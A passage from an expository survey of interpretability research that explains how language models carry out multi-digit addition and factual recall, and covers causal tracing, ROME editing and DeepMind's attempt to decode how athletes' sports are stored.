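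The model also uses its lookup features outside sums written with a plus sign. The 6 + 9 feature, for example, was active in citations of the journal *Polymer*. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model predicts the publication year of volume 36, 1995, by adding 36 to a year ending in 9, just before the journal was founded. When they replaced the 6 + 9 features with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A collection of memorised sums would be unlikely to transfer to citations in this way.

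When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1 from 6 + 9, but the graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately.

### Carrying

In 36 + 59, the tens digits add up to only 8, but the size estimate of about 92 already includes the extra ten, so an explicit carry is unnecessary. Longer additions need more precision. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Like Gemma 2 9B, the model writes one digit at a time from the left, so it has to anticipate carries. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential".

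$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \cdots,$$

where $r_1$ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total in the column after that, and so on. Rounding $\Phi$ down gives the carry. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right add up to 14 and 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$ and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

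In Qwen's last layer, the activations clustered by the digit the model was about to write, with smaller clusters for the carry. Between clusters, the activations changed smoothly with $\Phi$, and most errors occurred there. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates $\Phi$ imprecisely and then rounds it. If the true value is 0.98, a slight overestimate turns a carry of 0 into 1, which makes the digit one too high. This explains why so many errors are off by one. It also makes the carry more like Haiku's approximate total than like the whole number children write above a column. But most of the evidence comes from the layer just before the output, so it reveals more about the result than about how the model calculates it.

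Models can also prepare digits in advance. Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time, and 13 of the 22 directions that Juan and colleagues identified had little effect on the digit it was about to write. For pairs of numbers with the same first digit, swapping these directions changed the second digit as expected in 77.6% of cases, so the model had evidently worked out the second digit before writing the first.

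A transformer can learn an explicit carry if the input format gives it a position to store one. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any steps. It answered 89% correctly with spaces between the digits and 1% without them. The model trained with spaces represented each column's carry as an angle on a ring, at the space just before the digit. For one middle column, patching in a different carry at that position changed the digit by the expected amount at least 95% of the time. The experiment could not distinguish whether the patched activation held the carry or the column's total including the carry. Ordinary training text seldom provides such a position for a carry.

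A more general algorithm may also appear in the steps a model writes out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied Olmo-3-7B at three stages of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations, but changing those activations rarely changed the answer as predicted. On 64 pairs of problems, a learned swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases after the first stage and 12.5% after the last. Directly patching the eight tokens before a column's calculation never produced the predicted answer.

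The written steps had a clearer effect. In the final version of the model, blocking attention to statements about carries disturbed later predictions more than blocking attention to comparable random passages. All three versions also answered more accurately when they continued from steps the final version had written. Writing a carry in the text may make an internal representation of it less important, but Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong place or assumed the wrong form of representation.

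### Rival accounts, or two descriptions of one calculation?

Kantamneni and Tegmark's algorithm and Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics describe different parts of the calculation, although Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast the two. The heuristics describe when neurons fire and which answers they favour, while the helix describes the vector the neurons read. In GPT-J, the neurons with the largest direct effect on the output tended to raise and lower logits with the same period as the wave they read. A neuron with period 10 favours answers that share a last digit, so Nikankin and colleagues' program would label it a remainder or digit rule. A neuron that responds to the top of a slower wave looks like a range rule. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

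Some rules are harder to describe as waves. A wave with period 100 that peaks for results from 150 to 180 also peaks from 50 to 80, so Llama3-8B's neuron for 150 to 180 must also use another input, perhaps the linear part of the helix. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for sums that begin with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, which waves do not describe either.

The accounts conflict over whether the heuristic neurons share an input. On the helix account, the middle layers calculate the sum once, and later neurons use it in different ways. If the heuristics are independent, each neuron computes its output directly from the two original numbers, and the apparent helix for the sum could be just the combined output of many neurons that favour the right answer.

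One could distinguish these possibilities by running the model on 36 + 59 and, after the middle layers, replacing the helix for 95 with the helix for 72 while leaving the helices for 36 and 59 unchanged. If later neurons use the sum, those labelled for results in the 90s should become inactive, those for the 70s should become active, and the answer should change to 72. If they use the original numbers, their activations should hardly change. A narrower test would rotate only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so that they represent a last digit of 8 instead of 5. The activations of neurons for last digits should then change while those of neurons for broad ranges stay the same, and the answer should change to 98.

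Existing experiments provide partial evidence that the heuristics are readings of a shared sum. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas, neurons before layer 19 respond mainly to the separate numbers, and later ones mainly to their sum. Feucht and colleagues changed which month Llama named by setting its waves to a different sum, although they had to make the waves ten times their natural strength. Neither team traced such a change through neurons with heuristic labels. Many of the heuristics in these two models are probably readings of a shared sum, but the result for Gemma 4 makes it risky to assume the same of other models.

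Whether Haiku's two paths are one algorithm or several again depends on how one counts. They are separate mechanisms in that disrupting the last-digit path left the size path mostly intact. But both can be described by one strategy, which is to calculate the sum at several levels of precision and choose the number that fits them all. The frequencies in a modular-addition network are related in much the same way, so the result favours a single general strategy carried out by several mechanisms. Knowing the strategy is not enough to predict that the size estimate for 36 + 59 would centre on 92, or that reversing "ends in 9" would give 91. Those details depend on the individual features, and Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 that were prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model alone.

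## How several mechanisms add up when a model states a fact

A rule for even numbers can help a model with sums that never appeared in training, but the model has to store the connection between "Colosseum" and "Italy" during training because no rule links them. It will also have stored other facts about the Colosseum, such as its city and age, so it needs some way to select the one that answers the prompt.

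### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", where the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by" and the attribute to be recalled is "Apple". They describe three steps:

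1. Early layers, mainly MLP layers, enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many attributes of the subject.
2. Attention heads carry information about the relation to the last position of the prompt.
3. In later layers, heads attend from the last position to the enriched subject and extract the attribute that fits the relation.

The researchers found evidence for this order by stopping the last position from attending to certain tokens over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers.

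To test the third step, the researchers converted each attention layer's output at the last position into logits. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer gave the final answer the highest logit. At least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. When the researchers converted the subject's vector into logits, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the attention layers must do more than copy the highest-ranked tokens from that vector.

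*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed that the relation takes effect before the subject in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, Agarwal gave the model a prompt asking for the capital of France, but replaced the vector at the last position with one from a prompt asking for the language of Japan. In the middle layers, this usually made the model answer "French", so the transplanted vector evidently contained the request for a language but not yet the country. In late layers, the same replacement tended to produce "Japanese". By Agarwal's main criterion, the relation began to control the output 10 to 16 layers before the subject did.

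The first step varies more between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early attention layers contributed more than early MLP layers in models based on Qwen.

### Four mechanisms at the last position

In Geva and colleagues' account, the relation determines which attribute the heads extract. But Chughtai and colleagues looked at individual heads and found that many extract attributes that weren't requested. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, using 106 handwritten prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", that covered ten relations.

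They extended direct logit attribution to show which words a head's contribution came from. A head's output at the last position is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. If $A_k$ is its attention to position $k$, and $v_k$ is the vector it would add if it attended only to that position, then its contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

$$u_t \cdot a = \sum_k A_k \,(u_t \cdot v_k).$$

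Adding up the terms for the subject's tokens gives the contribution from the subject, and the same can be done for the relation's tokens. The researchers averaged both contributions to the right answer over all prompts with the same relation, then used the ratio between them to sort the heads. They arrived at four mechanisms:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They raise attributes of the subject.
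- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation as from the subject. They raise many possible answers of the kind the prompt calls for, such as countries.
- Mixed heads fall between these limits and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers at the last position also raise many answers of the right kind, without favouring the correct one.

The table shows how the four could combine on the Colosseum prompt. The logits are invented.

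| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from "The Colosseum" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed heads, from "is in the country of" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MLP layers at the last position | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 5 |

The first two rows favour things connected with the Colosseum, but Italy leads Rome by only one logit. The other three rows favour countries and leave Italy tied with Spain. Only Italy gains from both groups. If Italy, Rome and Spain were the only candidates, Italy would have a probability of 99%.

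The mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b show the same pattern on a smaller scale. On this prompt, a head in layer 23 added 0.96 to Italy's logit from the subject and 0.30 from the relation, and added 0.72 and 0.22 to Rome's. Another mixed head, in layer 26, raised Rome's logit by 1.21 in total and Italy's by only 1.07, so on its own it would have given the wrong answer.

The model's final ranking for the prompt was Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania has little to do with the Colosseum and Rome is not a country, but each would gain from one of the two groups. The ranking fits the additive account but does not prove it, because a model merely unsure of the answer might also rank other countries highly.

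### Heads that answer the wrong question

Stronger evidence comes from a prompt asking which country Michael Jordan is from, where a subject head still raised the logit for "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues say that such heads "misfire". One such head, in layer 22, attended strongly to Michael Jordan's name whatever the prompt asked, and basketball was the only sport it extracted.

The researchers also applied subject heads directly to the enriched vectors of different subjects. A head in layer 21 produced "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham, "tennis" for Roger Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. It produced no attribute with a probability above 1% for Stephen Hawking. A head in layer 17 produced both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, as the invented subject heads do in the table.

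Relation heads behaved in the opposite way. On the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the most important head favoured words such as "territory" and "countries", followed by the names of various countries, with England above France. The logits that these heads gave to different countries hardly changed when the researchers replaced the prompt's subject.

A head could still matter indirectly, by passing information about the subject to later layers. To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with the outputs those heads produced on a prompt about a different subject. For questions about sports, the model did no worse on average. For questions about countries, the right answer's lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. The heads therefore carried little information about the subject, at least for these two relations.

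Chughtai and colleagues estimated how much each part of the model contributed to the right answer's logit across all their prompts, leaving out several parts that lowered it. They measured this logit relative to the average over all tokens. Subject heads supplied 18% of it, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

They then removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits, while later layers still received its normal output. For questions of the form "is in the country of", the model's loss before any removal was 0.51, or a typical probability of about 60% for the right answer. Removing the relation heads' contribution raised the loss to 4.1, or a probability below 2%, and removing the subject heads' contribution raised it to 1.8.

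Loss rose in every such test, but by widely varying amounts. Without the subject heads' contribution, loss rose by only 17% for questions about sports. Without the relation heads' contribution, it rose by 11% for questions about a food's main nutrient. How much each of the four mechanisms matters depends on the kind of fact.

### What a comparison of two answers leaves out

The choice of comparison determines which of these mechanisms an analyst finds. In the invented table, Italy leads Spain by five logits, all from the first two rows. An analyst who measured only this lead would find no contribution from relation heads or MLP layers, which raise both countries' logits equally. Italy leads Rome by six logits, five of which come from the last three rows.

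Patching from a prompt about another building's country, or replacing the relation heads' outputs with their averages over questions about countries, would also fail to detect these heads, because both replacements still make countries more likely answers.

Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of the well-known GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Its discoverers compared the logits of the two names, so the circuit explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John" but not why it predicts a name at all. Chughtai and colleagues accept that this narrower question is worth studying, but argue that researchers should state which part of the behaviour they leave unexplained.

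### Selecting a fact or summing the evidence

Chughtai and colleagues' results conflict with a strict reading of Geva and colleagues' third step. If the relation determined which attribute the heads extract, a head should not extract "basketball" when the question is about a country. Chughtai and colleagues did find heads that the relation influenced this way. For example, the head in layer 17 attended more strongly to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or a city. But they found only a handful of cases, all involving attributes related to countries, and considered them relatively unimportant.

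Geva and colleagues' figure of 68.2% is for whole attention layers, so it does not show whether any single head picks out the right answer. A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The layer could rank "Italy" first because one head raised the scores of Italy and Rome while another raised those of Italy and Spain.

In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that attended only to the relation's tokens but still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. They suspected that earlier layers had copied facts about the player to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. Information at the relation's position can therefore be about the subject, and sorting contributions by position does not always separate the subject's contribution from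 the relation's.

The evidence on MLP layers at the last position is also mixed. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, 2024) found that some deep MLP layers in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models push the residual stream towards the right answer. *Back Attention* (2025) likewise reports that deeper neurons at the relation and last positions store connections that map a subject's features, together with a relation, to the answer.

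Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, had versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B list three answers to a question, such as three cities in a country. Attention heads in the middle layers mainly brought information about the subject to the last position, and the MLP layers there raised all three answers, including any already given. Later layers then lowered the answers already on the list. In Pythia-2.8b, last-position MLPs raised all answers of the right kind equally, but this may not hold for other models, since the MLP layers in these two clearly responded to the subject.

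These disagreements concern what each part contributes. The broader idea that several contributions add up is now widely accepted, and *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) includes it in its summary of how factual recall works.

The Colosseum case fits Chughtai and colleagues' guess that models can combine several shallow circuits more easily than they can build one long chain of steps. A subject head can raise the scores for Italy and Rome even if the relation hasn't yet reached the last position. However, the earlier evidence they cite for this guess comes from toy models.

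Their own evidence also has limits. They wrote their prompts by hand and mostly chose common, clear-cut categories such as sports and countries. They avoided questions with several acceptable answers and questions the model could answer by copying a word from the subject. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest logits, although the correct answer usually ranked first. They mostly measured direct effects on the output, and they do not claim to have found every mechanism.

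The categories are also somewhat arbitrary. On the Colosseum prompt, the subject accounted for almost nine times as much of the layer 26 mixed head's contribution to "Italy" as the relation did, and a slightly higher average would have made it a subject head. Heads can also contribute for reasons unrelated to the question. One head that helped with sports seemed to specialise in transport and things people consume. It may have helped because "golf" is also a car and "track" can belong to a railway.

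### Two routes for facts that change over time

Some questions require a third piece of information besides the subject and relation. Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, so identifying his team also requires the year. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, a Ministral model and a DeepSeek model based on Llama. Each prompt began with five completed examples about other subjects, relations and years.

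Blocking attention to the year revealed two routes by which the year affected the answer. In the subject-mediated route, the subject's tokens attend to the year in the early to middle layers. In the direct route, the last position attends to the year from the middle layers onwards.

To test the first route, the researchers ran a prompt with one year but, at the subject's last token, inserted the vector from a run with another year. This raised the logit of the answer for the inserted year, lowered that of the original answer, and hardly changed those of answers for other years. The vector for Ronaldo must contain something about Ronaldo in that particular year, because inserting only a general signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect.

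To test the direct route, they transferred only what the last position had read from the year. This restored 37% to 49% of the difference in the answers' relative logits between the two prompts. When they held the MLP layers at the last position fixed, the transfer restored almost nothing. Evidently, the attention heads move information about the year to the last position, and the MLP layers there turn it into a preference for one team.

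They then measured how the routes combine, using the lead of the right answer over the answer for another year. As an invented example, suppose this lead is 0.5 when nothing can attend to the year, 1.1 when only the subject can, and 0.9 when only the last position can. The route through the subject then adds 0.6 and the route through the last position adds 0.4, so if the routes are additive, the lead should be 1.5 when both are available.

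In three of the models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the gain from both routes together. In the DeepSeek model, the sum was 7% too low, a small but statistically significant difference. This result is more informative than the additivity of direct logit attribution, where the contributions always add up, because the effects of the two routes pass through many later layers that could have combined them differently.

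The direct route also did not act as a backup for the other route. Its contribution did not measurably increase when the researchers removed the year's influence on the subject's tokens. The enrichment of the subject may have a backup, however. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) found that for most facts, a second set of layers could also compute the attribute.

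The models used both routes for most questions. Among questions that gained from at least one route alone, 73% to 82% gained from each route alone, or 42% to 66% with a stricter threshold for a gain. The balance between the routes depended partly on the relation. The subject-mediated route supplied 64% to 75% of the combined gain for questions about what position someone held, compared with 20% to 46% for questions about sports teams. Questions that relied more on one route in one model also tended to do so in the others.

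Niwa and colleagues also found that the relation played a larger role in selecting heads than Chughtai and colleagues had found. Replacing "played for" with another relation changed which heads attended to the subject far more than changing the year did. They identified the 10% of heads whose attention to the subject was most sensitive to the relation, then removed what these heads copied from the subject. This changed the model's first choice in 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% when they did the same to other heads with contributions of similar size. In these models, the relation seems to help determine which heads attend to the subject, much as Geva and colleagues proposed, but this selection is compatible with the model adding up the results.

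The experiments used only English prompts from one dataset, with the year always first. A token can attend only to earlier ones, so the subject-mediated route would be impossible if the year came after the subject. The two routes accounted for 69% to 90% of the year's total effect, and the rest depended on other tokens attending to the year. For questions about sports teams, an analyst who traced only the subject-mediated route would miss more than half of the two routes' combined effect.

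## How facts are stored and looked up in the early layers

An attention head can extract "basketball" from the vector at Michael Jordan's last name only because earlier layers have added that fact to it. Many people share the surname Jordan, so these layers must combine the first and last names and then retrieve what the model learned about that person. Researchers who tried to read this lookup from the weights made much less progress than those who studied modular addition. Their failure is one of the main reasons to doubt that anyone can fully reconstruct a language model.

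### Causal tracing and ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. This form of denoising starts by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. With "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise usually stops the model from predicting the right answer, "Seattle". The researchers then restore one original activation at a time, leaving the noise in place. An activation's indirect effect is how much restoring it raises the probability of "Seattle".

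Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. At the same position, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs at most 1.6.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model add the subject's remembered properties. They located facts in a type of layer and at a token position, but did not assign each fact to its own layer. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

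To test this, they developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a single MLP layer. The layer's second weight matrix, $W$, turns the activations of its neurons into an output vector. ROME treats the activations as a key $k$ that identifies the subject, and the output as a value $v$ that carries facts about it. Suppose the aim is to move the Space Needle to Paris. The researchers obtain the key $k_*$ by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over 50 random opening texts. An optimiser then looks for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" but barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

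$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*},$$

where $C$ records how the neurons' activations vary together in Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For another key $k$, the output shifts in the same direction, but only by the fraction $(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k \,/\, (C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*$. This fraction is small for most other subjects, because $C^{-1}$ plays down the directions that many keys share.

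On 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset built to test such edits, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME always preferred the new answer to the old one, and it did so for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the statements just as reliably, but the model then preferred the right answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing where the model places the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

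### Tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If a fact is stored in the layer where causal tracing locates it, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and how much a ROME edit at each layer raised the probability of a chosen false answer.

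The two measurements were almost unrelated. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the usual editing range, for example at layers 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still worked.

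The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because most of the variation probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last. But the main finding also held for other measures of success, including performance on rephrased prompts. Erasing or strengthening a fact gave much the same result, and the tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation.

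Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Information accumulates in the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what several others have added. Causal tracing measures where the activations carry a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. A successful ROME edit is therefore poor evidence that the old fact was stored in the edited layer. Some users of ROME now skip the tracing step. For instance, *CounterMoral*, a 2026 study of editing moral judgements, used the default layer in its software.

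Locating facts with probes has proved more useful for editing than locating them with causal tracing. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used probes to find the layers where information about an athlete's sport builds up, then fine-tuned only the MLP layers in that range. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The original answers were harder to recover after these edits than after edits guided by causal tracing, whether through multiple-choice questions or by retraining the model on half of the altered facts. Edits based on tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Knowing where the lookup takes place can therefore help, but this experiment needed only a range of layers, not an account of what they compute.

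### Fifteen hundred athletes

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, December 2023), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is the most determined attempt to find out what these layers compute. The team chose a deliberately narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B completed prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. An example about golf preceded each prompt to avoid favouring any of the three sports. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

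Google DeepMind's researchers began by removing the parts of the model that the lookup did not need, as they describe in the second of the project's five posts. One attention head in layer 16 did much of the extraction. Replacing the model from that layer onwards with a fixed linear readout of three sports, derived from the head's weights, left accuracy at 98%. Attention from layer 2 onwards was also largely unnecessary. Without it, the simplified model reached 94% if enough MLP layers remained, and 85% if the readout came right after layer 6. The model looked up the sport even when the prompt contained only the athlete's name.

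For names of two tokens, the first two layers did little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The next five MLP layers, numbered 2 to 6 and containing about 50,000 neurons, turned this sum into a representation from which one could read the sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, the result was right 86% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three sports. The team had reduced the language model to a small network with known inputs and outputs, and only had to explain how the network computed one from the other.

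Their simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise whole names. Such a neuron could add 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", subtract 1, and replace negative results with zero. It would then respond to Michael Jordan but not to Michael Smith. Each neuron might serve several athletes, but it would do its work in one step and supply everything the model knew about the person. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed:

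- The five layers should work side by side. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, performance dropped, especially for connections that started at layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and removed the neurons one at a time. Neurons that mattered for one fact generally did not matter for another. The only exception was a moderate correlation between two facts whose answers were both years.
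- The neurons that influence the extraction head directly should combine the names themselves.

To test the last prediction, the team compared a neuron's response to a full name with its responses when one or both names were different. They added the first and last of these four responses and subtracted the middle two:

| What the neuron computes | Michael Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Jordan | Keith Smith | Result |
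|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both names present | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either name present | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Number of names present | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A positive result means the neuron's response depends on the combination of names. The neurons' results were positive, but typically only 23% of the effect came from the neuron's own non-linear step, because earlier layers had already combined the names.

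### Scrambling the names first

The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", allowed for such intermediate steps. As with the sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a neuron that reads the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The early layers might avoid this problem by scrambling each full name into a vector almost perpendicular to every other name's, as a hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Later layers could then match the scrambled vectors to sports.

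MLP outputs were larger for known names, and a probe's accuracy in predicting unseen athletes' sports rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with the largest step between layers 4 and 5. Pure scrambling would produce neither result, because it would treat famous and unknown names alike and reveal nothing about the sport until the matching began. But the layers did break up the simple sum. If a layer treated first and last names separately, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. By the team's measure, most layers were 60% to 70% of the way from that pattern to having no such structure.

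So a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which scrambling and matching overlap, may be right. But it predicts very little, and the team could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

They did find one neuron with a recognisable role, in layer 5. It responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Setting its activation to its average lowered the model's typical probability for "baseball" on baseball players from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplified a signal from earlier layers, but it still separated the two groups fairly well when the team removed that signal. It also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links".

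After six or seven months of full-time work, the team gave up on explaining the five layers. They suggested treating the layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of facts, much as the embedding turns a token into a vector, and studying how later layers use those facts. *Fact Finding* also acknowledges that 1,500 facts are few for 50,000 neurons, so many explanations could fit the data.

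### Why a lookup may have no short explanation

Google DeepMind then asked whether there had been anything to find. A task is pure memorisation if known examples are no help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers does not help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. The argument runs as follows:

1. To break a computation into readable steps, one needs intermediate results that stand for meaningful properties shared by many inputs, such as a vertical edge in a picture.
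2. In pure memorisation, no shared property helps to determine the answer. If one did, it would also help with new examples.
3. The useful intermediate results can therefore only be mixtures of individual cases. A neuron might respond with 3 to LeBron James, 1 to Aaron Judge, and so on through the list.
4. Such a description of a neuron is itself a table. The network becomes a sum of tables, and an explanation in these terms is no shorter than a list of the answers.

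There are $3^{1500}$ ways to assign three sports to 1,500 athletes, and $n$ binary digits can distinguish only $2^n of them. Given the list of names, describing most assignments therefore takes about $1500 \log_2 3 \approx 2{,}377$ binary digits. No notation can do much better unless the sports follow a pattern.

The table is 2,377 binary digits, less than 300 bytes, while the five MLP layers contain roughly 250 million weights. Anyone could use a printed copy of the table to predict the model's answers for these athletes. But the team lacked an account of how the weights produce the table. Without one, an analyst also cannot know what the same layers will do with names that are not on the list.

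The counting argument does not show that such an account must be long, because a network could store the same table simply, with one neuron per athlete. The team recognised this but saw no reason for training to favour such a wasteful arrangement over a dense, unreadable one. The argument's third step is therefore partly an empirical claim about what training tends to produce.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a method for constructing MLPs that store a given list of facts. It cites several studies in which trained models stored facts at the best rate that theory allows, up to a constant factor, so real models probably don't waste much space. If their layers resembled an efficient construction of this kind, researchers could briefly explain how those layers store facts, but nobody has shown such a resemblance for the layers in Pythia.

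Some models seem to have neurons for individual subjects. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person, place or organisation, whatever the prompt says about it. They chose the best candidate in Qwen2.5-7B for each of 200 well-known subjects, and 99% of these candidates were in the first six layers. In 131 cases, reversing the neuron's effect damaged recall for its own subject without disrupting the model generally. When Barack Obama's neuron was strongly reversed, the model kept 12% of its recall for Obama, by the study's measure, and almost all of its recall for Donald Trump. Misspellings of Obama's name usually activated the same neuron.

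They also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the subjects, and switched on one subject's neuron. The model's five most likely next tokens included a correct answer for 63.3% of the questions it could normally answer, but for only 1.8% when they used another subject's neuron.

This is a real but limited exception to the idea that a lookup contains nothing readable. The researchers chose famous subjects and tuned the strength of the intervention for each one, and the effects were weaker in the other six models they tested. The published list also gives the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, so the neurons are not strictly one per subject. Most importantly, such a neuron only identifies Obama. Other parts of the model still have to supply his birthplace and spouse, and the study does not explain how.

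### Facts that follow a rule of thumb

Few real facts are as arbitrary as the argument assumes. A person's name often hints at their country or language, and English plurals usually end in "s", with exceptions such as "children". Google DeepMind calls such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb" and expects the rules, but not the exceptions, to be interpretable inside a model. Even the athletes' sports were not entirely arbitrary, because a surname alone gave some information about which sport the person played.

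How much a rule shortens the explanation depends on how often it fails. Suppose 1,000 people come from two countries in equal numbers. Listing their countries takes 1,000 binary digits. If a rule based on names is right for 900 of them, we need only the rule and a list of the 100 exceptions. That list takes about 465 digits, so a rule with 90% accuracy saves only about half the digits.

Models can also answer factual questions using cues such as how a name sounds, apparently through a different mechanism from recall. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model could answer that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden either because it has learned that fact or because the name sounds Swedish. To separate the two, they generated names of people who do not exist and kept the questions that GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models still answered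 confidently. They ran causal tracing on these answers and on facts the models had probably memorised. Middle MLP layers were important for the memorised facts, as earlier work had found, while late MLP layers at the prompt's last token were critical for the answers based on cues.

This complicates the older results, because they average over statements that the model completes using different mechanisms. Meng and colleagues chose 1,209 CounterFact statements because GPT-2 XL completed them correctly. Of these, 510 probably allow a shortcut of this kind, and 365 concern subjects so obscure that the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

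It may also be possible to separate memorised content from general rules in the weights. According to Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, changing the weights in some directions affects the model's loss on very few examples, and these directions tend to hold memorised content. Directions that affect many examples tend to belong to shared computation. Separating the two could help analysts choose which part of a layer to try to interpret, but it wouldn't explain the memorised part.

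### Many steps, and more than one route

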